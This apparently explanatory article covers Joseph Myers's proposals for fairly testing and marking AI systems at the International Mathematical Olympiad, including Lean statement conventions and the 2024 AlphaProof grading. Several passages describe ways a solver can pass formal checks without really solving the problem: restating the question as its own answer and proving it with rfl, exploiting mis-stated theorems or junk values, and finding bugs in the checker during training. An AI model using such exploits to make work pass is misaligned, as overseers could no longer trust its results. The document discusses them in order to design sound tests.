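# Joseph Myers on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad

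## Who is Joseph Myers, and how are olympiad answers marked?

Joseph Myers is a British mathematician and software developer who has written a good deal about how to judge AI systems that attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth 7 points each. AI researchers have used it to test machine reasoning for several years. Myers chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 contest. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) names Myers and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers as the graders of the company's solutions that year. Myers also contributes to mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Most of Myers's opinions on AI and the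 IMO are in posts on Zulip, the Lean community's chat site.

### Myers's work

Myers sat the IMO twice for the United Kingdom and won gold both times, scoring 40 points out of 42 in 1994 and 37 in 1995, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for each year. Myers writes in *My mathematics* that they received a Cambridge PhD in combinatorics in 2003 and joined the British Mathematical Olympiad Committee in 2010. Their career since has been in computing. The *UK IMO Register*, a record of past British teams that Myers has kept since 1996, lists CodeSourcery, Mentor Graphics, Siemens and Red Hat as employers.

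They help maintain GCC, a widely used compiler for C and other languages, and glibc, the GNU project's standard library for C. The GNU C Library manual credits them with numerous fixes to its mathematical functions, among much else. This work involves a fair amount of close reading. Myers's page *GCC, glibc, GNU toolchain and C standards development* lists 18 defect reports they submitted on the C standard, the official document that defines the language. They later paid the same attention to what a text strictly requires when writing about how to state olympiad problems for machines.

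Many mathematicians will know Myers from *An aperiodic monotile* (2023), which he wrote with David Smith, Craig Kaplan and Chaim Goodman-Strauss. The paper presented the "hat", a single flat shape whose copies cover the plane without gaps but never in a repeating pattern. Myers has since been formalizing this work in Lean, in a repository that *A Strongly Aperiodic Monotile in Three Dimensions* (2026) cites.

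Myers chaired the Problem Selection Committee for the 2024 IMO in Bath. Each country may submit up to six problems, and the committee narrows these to a shortlist. A member of the 2023 committee recalls in *imo psc 2023* that it dropped every problem that relied on either of two theorems, because students who had never met them would have been at a disadvantage. Members of that committee also had to serve as coordinators, the markers whom the host appoints. Myers says in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* that, while chairing the committee, they wrote Lean versions of all the non-geometry problems on the 2024 shortlist before the contest. The geometry problems had to wait because mathlib still lacked too many of the definitions, as Myers (2025) explained in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments*.

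Myers has followed AI attempts from close to the marking process. In July 2023, Myers reported in *Current status?*, a Zulip thread Kevin Lacker opened in 2020, that a coordinator had tried ChatGPT on that year's first problem and posted the result on the coordinators' internal Discord server. The output was "a load of nonsense", and ChatGPT had not even guessed the right answer.

### How coordinators mark a script

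Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers, one on each of two consecutive days. They have four and a half hours to solve the three problems on each paper, and they write in their own language. They can earn a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each problem. Before the contest, the Chief Coordinator directs the writing of a mark scheme for each problem, setting out the points for partial progress, and the Jury, made up mainly of the leaders of the national teams, approves it.

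After the exam, the leader and deputy leader of each team read their own contestants' scripts, and the coordinators read the same scripts independently. Two coordinators then meet two people from the team and try to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the decision goes to the Problem Captain, who is in charge of marking that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and as a last resort to the Jury. For the host country's scripts, the leaders of the country that proposed the problem take the coordinators' place, presumably to avoid favouritism.

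In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025), who blogs as vEnhance, describes marking from the coordinators' side. In 2024 Chen coordinated Problem 5, about a snail called Turbo who must cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. One monster hides in every row except the first and last, and no column contains two. A monster sends Turbo back to the top, but Turbo remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough, which is three, and prove it.

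To prove that three attempts suffice, Turbo first walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. If that monster is not at the edge of the grid, Turbo can try to get round it on either side, and at least one side is open because the third row holds only one monster. Once underneath, Turbo can go straight down, because the column has no other monster in it. A monster at the edge is harder, since it leaves only one side to pass on. In that case Turbo descends in a staircase, moving away from that edge, and either reaches the bottom or meets another monster lower down. If it meets one, the rest of that monster's row must be safe, so Turbo can follow the row back to the first monster's column and descend there.

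The coordinators took most of a day to write the first draft of the mark scheme. They gave only 1 point out of 7 for the idea that settles the easier case (a monster that Turbo can pass on both sides) and 1 point for the idea that settles the harder one (two monsters that let Turbo slip in behind the higher one). The scheme had other items, but for almost all scripts only these two mattered, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

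Steep marking like this is traditional. In a separate post on rubrics, Chen gives the old rule of thumb: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip the contestant could have repaired, 5 for a small gap that isn't central to the proof, 2 for a lot of progress, 1 for something significant and non-trivial, and 0 for special cases and busy work. In a two-part problem, either part alone might be worth 2 points and both together 7. Chen thinks recent schemes follow this pattern less often, though the one for Turbo clearly did.

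With marks this coarse, much depends on how the scheme defines an idea, and the coordinators have to write it before they see any scripts. For Turbo, they were lucky to be able to prove that every correct strategy falls within a narrow family. They settled on wording that Chen calls clumsy but mathematically airtight, and Chen then spent several meetings explaining it to leaders with diagrams. Problem 3 in 2025 went less smoothly. The coordinators argued at length over a deduction that, as far as Chen could tell, no contestant made, but they did not foresee that some students would prove a key step only under an extra assumption. Marks also depended on whether a student had claimed something for some prime, for all large primes or for all odd primes. The scheme was harsh, and Chen several times had to fetch the Problem Captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

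A leader defends at most six contestants' scripts on each problem, while Chen's table in 2025 had about a hundred. Seeing that many scripts lets coordinators mark similar ones consistently. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* lists the confidential marking scheme, the leaders' arguments, and discussion with other coordinators and Problem Captains among the things coordinators use to decide a mark.

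Myers described the marking on 28 June 2025 in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a Zulip thread that Andy Jiang started. Another participant had assumed that anyone who solved four problems would get at least a point on the other two. Myers disagreed. They wrote that leaders are good at asking for points for work that vaguely resembles something in the marking scheme, and that coordinators are good at refusing, though they also point out marks that a leader has missed. On Problems 3 and 6, usually the hardest of each day, the most obvious ideas may earn nothing.

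A single point can decide a medal, because the Jury sets the thresholds only after the marking. The regulations allow medals for at most half the contestants, unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. That means about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The IMO counts 609 contestants in 2024 and 630 in 2025, which would give about 51 and 52 gold medals. But 58 contestants won gold in 2024, with a threshold of 29 points, and 67 in 2025, with a threshold of 35.

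Ties explain much of the excess. By Chen's count, 45 contestants scored exactly 35 points in 2025, so a threshold of 36 would have left only 22 gold medals. The cutoff depends on how hard the problems are. Chen solved Problem 3 that year within an hour of waking, and knew from then on that the cutoffs would be high. In 2019, according to the IMO, the gold cutoff was 31. A gold medal therefore ranks contestants against others who faced the same problems that year, and 35 points in 2025 is not necessarily a better performance than 29 in 2024. A grader at the 2025 contest writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the exam varies too much for anyone to compare AI models from 2025 exactly with those from 2024.

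### Lean and the two kinds of test

Lean replaces much of this negotiation with a mechanical check. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

```
theorem consecutive (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The top line states that for every natural number n, the product of n and n + 1 is even. The line below proves it by citing a theorem already in mathlib. Lean accepts the proof only if the cited theorem gives exactly the stated claim, and otherwise reports an error. A proof of an olympiad problem is far longer, but Lean checks it the same way. Myers has written several such solutions for mathlib's archive of competition problems and worked on the library's geometry.

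In a formal-to-formal test, the AI receives the problem in Lean and must answer with a proof in Lean. In an informal-to-informal test, both the problem and the answer are in ordinary language. The IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 proposal to build an open-source AI that wins an IMO gold medal, used the formal-to-formal version and allowed no partial credit. The labels refer only to the input and output, so Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, classifies a system that reads and writes prose as informal-to-informal even if it uses Lean internally.

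Myers wrote in Jiang's thread that formal-to-formal attempts are easier to mark, so long as the only possible scores are 0 and 7. Without partial credit, a marker only needs to know whether the Lean file proves the theorem. An unfinished file may well contain a good idea, perhaps the one that earned human contestants a point for Turbo, but to award that point someone would have to compare the file with the mark scheme and argue about it, which Lean was supposed to make unnecessary. Even with 0-or-7 scoring, Myers requires that the Lean statement match the original problem and that a person check the answer where a problem asks for one as well as a proof. The checking procedure also has to be sound, and Myers noted that AI systems can discover bugs in it during training.

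All-or-nothing marking is harsher than the marking people face at the IMO. Myers, for example, scored 40 points in 1994, with four 7s and two 6s. Counting only the perfect solutions would reduce that to 28, in a year when a British teammate won bronze with 29. But anyone working in Lean sees error messages and can fix a slip before submitting the proof, so the comparison is not quite fair to either side.

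A prose proof has no such check. A good mathematician can often see that it is complete, but if it has a gap, only someone with the mark scheme can tell whether to deduct one point or six. In January 2023, in Lacker's thread, Myers described the human mark schemes as "non-public, not collected anywhere", and added that judging vague prose depends on a shared understanding of what counts as a full solution. Myers wanted any informal attempt to go to someone who had coordinated the same problem at the same IMO, who would know the scheme and have applied it to many human scripts.

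They held to this in June 2025, when Jason Rute asked whether MathArena, a project that tests AI models on recent competitions, had marked AI answers to the USA Mathematical Olympiad fairly. Myers replied that they did not know that contest's mark schemes and could not say how close MathArena's were. They assumed that AI scores are properly comparable with human scores only if the markers used the same scheme for both.

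## What rules and problem statements did Myers propose for AI entrants?

Myers made his first proposals for the IMO Grand Challenge, which stated problems in Lean, required proofs in Lean and gave no partial credit. Under its preliminary rules, an AI would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, like a human contestant, but could use any amount of computing power in that time. Lean's kernel, its core proof-checking program, had to check each proof within ten minutes. Developers had to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest, and it could not query the internet.

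Daniel Selsam, a founder of the challenge who then worked at Microsoft Research, explained the thinking in Commelin's *F2F* (2019), a Zulip thread. Selsam wanted people to agree on the scoring beforehand, and feared that they would argue afterwards if human judges decided the score. The ten-minute limit was meant to discourage proofs made of huge numbers of tiny steps. If a program won gold with proofs nobody could follow, Selsam would have considered that more a quirk of the test than progress in AI.

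Selsam described the rules as "very much up for debate", and they remained unsettled. Jason Rute, an AI researcher and a regular in these discussions, asked in *Is this happening in 2020?* (2020) which version of Lean entrants would use and whether they would have to find answers for themselves, but nobody could tell him. In Rute's *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (2021), Selsam doubted that the open-source rule would survive if the winner were some organisation's only billion-dollar model. The rules were not urgent, since no system was close to ready. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, predicted in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) that an entry that year would "probably get a zero".

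Myers was not on the challenge's committee, which never adopted final rules. Kevin Buzzard, a committee member and mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in Lacker's thread in January 2023 that the committee was inactive as far as Buzzard knew, and in August that it had done nothing in years. Myers's influence came through their posts, which Buzzard called excellent. Buzzard could think of no job for the committee except summarising some of them.

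### Four conditions for entrants

Myers set out a first list of rules in November 2022, in Sid's *Meta IMO result* (2022), a thread about Meta's announcement that its AI had solved ten IMO problems. Buzzard had asked Meta's researchers about this at a conference and learned that "IMO problems" did not mean problems that had appeared at an IMO. Buzzard also described a problem where the task was to find the smallest N with a certain property. The Lean version required only a proof that N is at least 19, not a proof that 19 has the property, so the program tried every number from 1 to 18 and found that none worked.

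Under Myers's rules, an entrant would score 0 on any problem whose formal statement turned out to be wrong or to give too much away. Myers also wanted the contest to start at once, although they put an existing AI's chance of solving a typical new Problem 1 or 4 in algebra or number theory at perhaps 1% or 2%. Myers argued that five years of zeros followed by a success would be more informative than twenty years without entrants until somebody felt confident of winning.

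On 10 January 2023, in Lacker's thread, Myers reduced the rules to four conditions for keeping entrants honest. First, the problems must be new, and entrants must finish coding and training before the IMO. Otherwise, the AI may have already read a prose solution and only need to translate it.

Myers was still asking about this three years later. In *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (2026), Junqi Liu announced that an AI agent had solved every problem on the 2025 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. The accompanying paper described different budgets for different problems and a special mechanism for one of them. Myers asked who had made these choices, and when. He would consider the result a genuine AI solution if the team had frozen the system before the exam and the AI had made every later choice alone, but much more like a collaboration between people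 and AI if people had adjusted the settings after looking at earlier attempts. Liu replied that the team had worked out the budgets after the proofs were finished and that the agent had come up with the mechanism by itself, but did not say whether the team had frozen the system before the exam.

The second condition is that marking be public and as objective as possible, so that outsiders can verify a score. This stops developers from giving themselves full marks for a vague argument. A Lean proof largely satisfies this condition, but a prose proof still needs a coordinator to mark it.

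Third, entrants must declare publicly beforehand that they are taking part. If ten groups try the problems in private and only the one with a good score announces it, the public will greatly overestimate how well AI performs. Fourth, people other than the entrant must agree before the competition that the formal statements are accurate translations. An entrant who writes the statements alone can choose, perhaps without meaning to, a version that suits their program.

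In August 2023 Yutaka Nagashima asked in the same thread about entering the 2024 contest with Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. Nagashima planned to submit the program before the IMO, which met the first condition, but then to translate the problems personally, because the wording could dramatically change the difficulty of the proof search. Myers saw this effect of wording as a reason not to let entrants translate the problems. Myers told Nagashima to publish the translation rules before the IMO and to commit to announcing the results even if the program solved nothing, and added that all entrants using Isabelle should work from the same statements. Buzzard was more relaxed, and said that "anything goes right now" because the IMO was too hard for any system.

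Myers's proposed rules were in some ways less strict than the original ones. They would have allowed any proof assistant, and closed systems too, as long as entrants published their solutions in full. Allowing closed systems seems realistic, given who could afford to build the strongest models, but it weakens the first condition, because outsiders who cannot inspect a system have to take the developer's word for when its training stopped.

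Rute agreed with testing on fresh problems but thought the Grand Challenge took the idea too far, because six problems that hard give very little signal. An AI might improve a great deal and still score 0. Myers replied that entrants could agree on ten national and regional olympiads that set original problems every year. Ten papers of six problems would give sixty results instead of six, many of them on easier problems. He also suggested using the rest of the IMO shortlist, which stays confidential for a year, but warned that someone may post the problems online during that year because countries use them in their own selection tests.

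The ten olympiads seem to me a good answer to Rute, though there is a limit to how easy the problems can get. Myers (2025) later pointed out that in a much easier problem, most of the work may be understanding precisely what the question means. A solver given a formal statement doesn't have to do that work.

### Problems that ask for an answer

Many IMO problems ask contestants to determine something and then prove that they are right. Such problems are awkward to put into Lean, and Myers shows why with a toy example in IMOLean, their public collection of IMO problems stated in Lean. The problem is to find every exponent n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If we write `Solvable n` for that condition, the Lean version looks roughly like this:

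```
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry
theorem result : {n | Solvable n} = answer := sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a gap for the solver to fill. A legitimate answer is {1, 2}, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 3² + 4² = 5². The proof then has to rule out every larger exponent, which is Fermat's Last Theorem (Myers labels the problem "IMO 1637", after the year usually given for Fermat's famous note). But a solver could also do this:

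```
def answer : Set ℕ := {n | Solvable n}
theorem result : {n | Solvable n} = answer := rfl
```

Here the "answer" is a copy of the question, and `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself. Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true, so a person has to check whether the "answer" actually answers the question.

People had looked for a way round this since the challenge began. In Rute's *How to help?* (2019), Selsam considered accepting certain forms of answer automatically, but the mathematician Floris van Doorn kept finding ways to cheat. One used a 2019 problem about finding all pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. A program could prove only that both numbers must be below 10^(10^100), then define its answer as the finite list of pairs below that bound that satisfy the equation, without finding any of them. Selsam gave up on automatic acceptance and concluded that people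 should check all the answers. Although the Grand Challenge's launch page had promised to "eliminate the need for human judges", these problems still required them.

A common shortcut is to put the correct answer into the Lean statement and ask only for the proof. Myers calls this easy mode. In standard mode, which others call hard mode, the AI must find the answer itself. Miroslav Olšák defended the shortcut in Lacker's thread, arguing that the proof is the main part of any IMO problem. Van Doorn held a similar view in 2019, until Patrick Massot objected that even that year's easy first problem becomes much easier once you know the solutions. Van Doorn then agreed that the answer is a useful hint about which approaches are likely to work.

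Myers accepts easy mode and suggested it for a separate test, in which an AI translates a human's prose solution into Lean. But they want it labeled, because someone who reads that an AI solved an IMO problem will assume it did what the contestants did. In 2022 they proposed putting the label in the problem's name, as in `imo_2006_p3_easy_mode`. The label can matter a lot when interpreting a score. Myers noted that all five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO were "determine" problems, so a developer using easy mode would have given the AI five answers.

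### How a statement goes wrong

A Lean statement can differ from the problem it is supposed to express, even when the problem has no answer to find. A Lean function must return some value for every input of the right type, so operations that are undefined in ordinary mathematics return what Lean users call junk values. Division by zero returns 0, and so does 3 − 5 in the natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero.

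Lean's conventions for division and subtraction can easily change what a statement means. On paper, x/y = 0 only if x = 0, but Lean defines division by zero as 0, so 7/0 = 0. And a − b + b ought to equal a, but in Lean's natural numbers 3 − 5 is 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. An AI once appeared to solve Problem 6 from the 2001 IMO, but the Lean statement, from the miniF2F benchmark, wrongly used natural-number subtraction.

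Under IMOLean's conventions, if a problem divides by y in its assumptions, the Lean version must also assume that y is not zero. If the division is in the conclusion, the solver has to prove that y is not zero. Myers allows exceptions where the junk value does not change the result. For example, n(n − 1)/2 gives the right value at n = 0 even though Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0.

Sometimes the mistake is in the English problem statement. Problem 5 from 1971 asks for a proof that, for every m, there is a finite set of points in the plane such that each point of the set is at distance 1 from exactly m others. The version on the IMO's website does not say that the set must be non-empty, which makes the problem trivial because the empty set has no points that could break the condition. David Renshaw, who runs Compfiles, another collection of competition problems in Lean, noticed this in September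 2025. In the discussion in Myers's *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), Myers produced a scan of the paper contestants had received, which says "non-empty". Most of the pre-2006 papers on the IMO's site are retyped and sometimes paraphrased, and Myers had found others with errors, including one from 1981 with cubes in place of squares. Myers bases IMOLean on the original English papers and asks former contestants to send in scans.

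The most reliable way to check a Lean statement is to write a full solution in Lean, but this takes a lot of work for many combinatorics and geometry problems. As an easier alternative, Myers suggests using a checklist of common mistakes and having several people compare the English and Lean statements word by word in both directions.

### One Lean version for all entrants

Myers published the conventions in January 2025 and proposed that all entrants each year use a single Lean version of the problems, written by someone independent. At the IMO, contestants who read the same language get the same paper. If each company translates the problems itself, one AI may do better than another only because its developers chose more convenient wording. Public conventions would also let developers write practice problems in the same style. Myers did not mind if developers tried their own translations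 as well, since they could compare the two scores to see how much the wording mattered.

Myers saw a practical difficulty in mathlib's constant changes. An AI trained on an old version has learned that version's theorem names and may do worse on a newer one, so its developers would want the organisers to fix a version long in advance. But if entrants are to share useful additions to mathlib along the way, everybody needs a recent version. Myers leaned towards using a recent version, announced shortly before the start, because mathematicians need tools that keep up with the library. Siddhartha Gadgil agreed, and thought this would favour systems that are useful to Lean users over those built only to show off technical skill.

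Eric Wieser, who later answered for Google's own collection of IMO statements, proposed a different format. Wieser would make the whole question a definition that takes the answer as an input:

```
def Question (answer : Set ℕ) : Prop := {n | Solvable n} = answer
```

The question then has no gaps, and two people who have translated the same problem can prove their versions equivalent without knowing the answer. Myers replied that this moves a problem's assumptions away from their usual place in a Lean theorem, and that the proof of equivalence is that simple only if both people chose the same type of object for the answer. Neither point seems decisive, because a fair comparison depends more on entrants using the same format than on which format they use. Wieser had more success with a complaint about imports. Myers had planned to load only the parts of mathlib that each statement needed,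 and Wieser warned that later reorganisations of mathlib would keep breaking the files. Within three weeks Myers had switched to loading all of mathlib.

Myers's conventions also let a problem introduce separate definitions, which became a point of dispute over Problem 5 of 2024. Myers posted Lean statements of all six 2025 problems on 16 July 2025, but could not make anyone use them.

### Geometry and the formal-imo benchmark

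A shared version is only possible if Lean can express the problem. Under their 2022 rules, Myers would have awarded no scores on a problem that nobody could state reasonably naturally with the definitions already in the library. This would have excluded much of geometry. When the 2020 papers came out, Myers wrote in Selsam's thread *Geometry* (2020) that mathlib was some way from being able to express Problem 1, because it had no definition of a convex quadrilateral or its interior.

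IMOLean lists the 32 geometry problems set from 2006 to 2025. It marks 14 as ready to state, and each of the other 18 needs at least one missing definition, such as an arc, an angle bisector or a convex polygon. A benchmark limited to the 14 would have almost no problems about quadrilaterals, so an AI could score well without being any good at them. For this reason, Myers argued in April 2025 that people should go through past problems and add the missing definitions before building a benchmark. Myers was less concerned about missing theorems, because an AI useful in research has to be able to prove basic facts about a new definition itself.

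Myers has done much of this work. In *One olympiad geometry problem formalised* (2020), they reported a Lean solution to a geometry problem easier than those at the IMO. The solution had needed about 1,000 lines of general results that belonged in mathlib. They thought filling such gaps should count as work on the Grand Challenge as much as training AIs. They later added a solution to Problem 2 from the 2019 IMO. According to the Lean community's documentation, most of that proof establishes nondegeneracy conditions, such as two points being different, which a solution on paper would not discuss.

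In 2025 Myers added definitions for tangency and for the incenter and excenters of a triangle, the centres of the circles that touch all three of its sides or their extensions. With these, mathlib had everything needed to state that year's geometry problem. Myers then worked towards a proof of the 2024 geometry problem, Problem 4, and announced in *PRs towards IMO geometry 2024 P4* (2025) on 1 December 2025 that it was finished. The proof completed the set of Lean solutions to the 2024 problems. Lean users had long been able to state Problem 4, but proving it took about 100 contributions to mathlib, some of which were still awaiting review in February 2026.

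Polygons, arcs, areas and a convenient definition of an angle bisector were still missing in January 2026. The Hausdorff measure, one of mathlib's general measures of size, uses a different scale from ordinary area. By the formula Myers gave in Liu's thread, it would make the area of a unit square 4/π, or about 1.27, so Myers wants to add a rescaled version.

Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* has Lean statements of past IMO problems, excluding geometry. Google wrote some of the statements and adapted others from miniF2F and mathlib. The benchmark differs from IMOLean in several ways. Its statements include the answers, so they are in easy mode as published, although a marker shows where each answer is. Google also prefers to fit a problem's special terms into a single theorem instead of defining them separately, and it uses a mixture of styles for geometric and finite objects.

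Myers went through the collection in November 2025, in *formal-imo (discussion)* (2025). Google DeepMind's paper had described it as covering all non-geometry problems, but the entry for Problem 3 of 2012, a guessing game against a liar, was an empty placeholder. Wieser replied that the team had decided a correct statement was not worth the time, and that the paper marked the problem as "not formalized". Myers thought writing one would take an hour or two with free use of separate definitions. Myers also asked whether Google would fix mistakes, add problems and move its definitions into mathlib. Wieser promised to fix mistakes and keep up with new versions of Lean, and said the team was unlikely to work on making the style more consistent but would welcome contributions.

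Myers also objected to any exclusion of geometry. They think of competition problems as part of one subject, and know from selecting them how arbitrary the categories can be. One problem on the 2019 shortlist was classified as geometry for a while before the committee moved it to combinatorics, partly because another candidate problem had more geometry in its solution.

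## What did the 2024 grading of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 establish?

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28 out of 42 points on that month's IMO problems, one point below the gold threshold. They earned full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6, and no points on the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. According to Google DeepMind, only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. No AI had reached medal level on an IMO paper before. Myers called the result "clearly a very substantial advance" in a news story that Predictive Analytics World (2024) reprinted.

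### How the two systems worked

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. To train it, the developers collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translate them into some 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Many of the translations were presumably inaccurate, but that did little harm. Jason Rute, who had watched a talk on the system, noted in Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a Zulip thread, that AlphaProof can also practise by disproving false statements.

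AlphaProof learned from these exercises through AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master chess and Go. At each point in a proof, Lean displays what remains to be proved. A language model suggests tactics, commands that each carry out a step, and AlphaProof searches through possible sequences of them. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, training reinforces the choices that led to it.

The developers continued this training during the contest. AlphaProof generated variations of each IMO problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from its successes until it found a full solution to the original. This helps because the model learns little from a search that never finishes a proof, but it may be able to solve some of the variations.

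AlphaGeometry 2 uses its own formal language. A language model suggests additions to the diagram, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. Problem 4 was to prove that two angles in a figure containing a triangle ABC with incenter I add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI that makes AEB a right angle. The midpoint of AB, which was already in the figure, is then equally far from A, B and E, and several pairs of similar triangles appear. The system finished the proof within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. Before the contest, it could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

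### What Gowers and Myers marked

DeepMind asked Gowers and Myers to score the solutions by the IMO's rules. Neither seems to have published an account of how they did this. Myers's fullest description is a single sentence in Siobhan Roberts's (2024) New York Times article on the result, where he said that they had "endeavored to assess the A.I. attempts consistently" with that year's marking of human attempts. Scientific American also reports that the two used the same criteria as for the contestants. It is unclear whether they had all the mark schemes, or whether they saw any unfinished work on Problems 3 and 5.

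Myers was well prepared. They had been a coordinator at earlier IMOs, and they explained in Wieser's thread that they had written Lean solutions to Problems 1 and 6 before the contest and to Problem 2 during it. Their solution to Problem 2 follows one in Ben Green's mark scheme, so they had access to at least one of the confidential schemes.

These were the same three problems that AlphaProof solved. Because all three had Lean proofs, the markers probably had little to check except the statements and the answers. Problem 4 needed more judgement because AlphaGeometry 2's proof was not in Lean.

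The 28 points therefore show that the systems produced four complete solutions, but not that they would have won silver as contestants. People translated the problems by hand before the systems started, and some solutions took more than 60 hours, while students had nine hours for the whole contest. Kevin Buzzard asked, with a smile, whether you can claim a silver medal if one problem took you three days. Gowers wrote that the students "would undoubtedly have scored higher" with that much time per problem, but he expected the systems to get faster.

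David Silver of DeepMind told Roberts that speed was "really just a matter of how much compute power" one is prepared to use. If so, the score depends partly on DeepMind's budget. Three days after the announcement, Myers listed the work that remained: scoring above silver, doing it with open-source AI, doing it within limits on time and computing power, and handling geometry in the same language as the other problems.

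The marks also don't measure how clever the solutions were, since coordinators give a correct proof 7 points either way. Gowers praised a "non-obvious construction" as well beyond what they had thought possible, and Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) mentions Gowers' surprise at some of the ideas. But the research group Epoch AI judges in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that AlphaProof solved its one very hard problem, presumably Problem 6, by something close to brute force.

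### Did AlphaProof have the answers in advance?

Problem 6 also led some readers to suspect that DeepMind had given AlphaProof the answer. The problem is about functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to show that there is a whole number c such that, for any function of this kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies. They also had to find the smallest such c, which is 2.

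The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, shows why 1 is not enough. It meets the condition, and f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 when it is not. A full solution also has to prove that no function meeting the condition gives more than two values.

The theorem that DeepMind published already has the 2 in it. In simplified form, with `Bound c` standing for the condition on c, it looks like this:

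```
theorem p6 : IsLeast {c : ℤ | Bound c} 2
```

`IsLeast` means that 2 is the smallest member of the set. If AlphaProof had started from this theorem, it would have been working in easy mode. The mathematician Heather Macbeth asked about this in Wieser's thread within half an hour of the announcement. Buzzard replied that AlphaProof had found the answers itself, and that otherwise Buzzard "would have been ripping the claim to shreds". Floris van Doorn then asked whether AlphaProof had received a theorem with a blank in place of the answer. Wieser, who worked on the system, confirmed that it had. The developers had also added safeguards to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed what kind of object the answer was.

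The AlphaProof paper, published in Nature in November 2025, explains where the answers came from in a passage that Oliver Tacmon quotes in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers, giving it access to Python and some handwritten examples. According to Gowers, the system eliminated many candidates by finding easy counterexamples. AlphaProof then worked on the rest, and the published theorem contains a 2 because that was the candidate it proved.

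So DeepMind did not supply the answer, and the system worked in what Myers calls standard mode, though the guesses came from a general-purpose language model and not from AlphaProof's own search. They included the right answer to all four problems that required one, even Problem 5, which AlphaProof never proved.

### The result under Myers's four conditions

Myers does not seem to have judged the 2024 result against their four conditions from Lacker's thread. The assessment below applies those conditions to what DeepMind and others have published, and Myers might weigh the facts differently.

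The problems were new, as Myers required. But he also wanted entrants to finish training before the IMO, and AlphaProof kept training during it. This broke the wording of the condition more than its purpose, which was to stop an AI from learning from somebody else's solution. AlphaProof was learning from variations of the problems that it had generated, with Lean checking the proofs. Outsiders cannot check whether anybody adjusted the system over those three days, when people were already discussing the problems online, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

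DeepMind did fairly well on public and objective marking. It published its solutions, and David Renshaw soon ran all three Lean proofs through a tool that animates them. Lean experts, not AlphaProof, added the English comments in those proofs to help readers. Lean cannot confirm the proof for Problem 4, so the judgement of Gowers and Myers carries more weight there.

DeepMind did not announce beforehand that it was taking part. It discussed its plans with Gowers a couple of weeks ahead, but the students did not know. Roberts reports that this was partly because the researchers did not want to steal the spotlight. That was considerate, but it also meant that DeepMind could have kept quiet about a bad score. The company also tested a third system, which worked in ordinary language, on the same problems. In its announcement, DeepMind said that the results "showed great promise" but gave no score.

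DeepMind also did not have its Lean statements agreed independently before the contest. Myers had already written statements of the non-geometry problems, but had not followed consistent conventions or checked most of them by writing a solution. After the announcement, readers could compare DeepMind's versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6 with the English, but not its versions of Problems 3 and 5, which DeepMind did not release at the time. Wieser suspected that the unreleased statements offered nothing beyond the versions by Myers and Renshaw.

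### Was 28 points "morally" gold?

The systems finished one point short of gold. In June 2025, Ralph Furman argued in Jiang's thread that their performance was "morally" gold, because any student who solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 would definitely get at least a point on the other two. Furman thought that even "LLM slop" would. Myers responded by explaining how hard coordinators make it to earn partial credit. He added that AI researchers might argue for interpreting such slop as worth something, but that this doesn't make it worth anything.

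Furman is probably right about students. Only five people solved Problem 6, so at most five solved all four of those problems, and contestants that strong will usually have found something useful on the others. But we can't infer much about AlphaProof from this, because it had no written script to put before a coordinator. It had the correct answer to Problem 5, which was three attempts, but the answer alone was probably worth no marks. By Evan Chen's account of the marking, nearly all the partial credit was for ideas about getting past the monsters.

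### Why the proofs contain pointless steps

Van Doorn described AlphaProof's Lean proofs as "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The solution to Problem 2 begins with induction, which normally means proving a statement for a starting case and then showing that each case implies the next. AlphaProof applied induction to the number 12, written as 10 + 2, before introducing any variables. It then proved everything of substance in the starting case. The other case was trivial because the statement to prove was the same as the assumption.

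Kevin Lacker compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would play pointless moves once it was winning. A proof with wasted steps is still valid, so there may have been little pressure on AlphaProof to avoid them.

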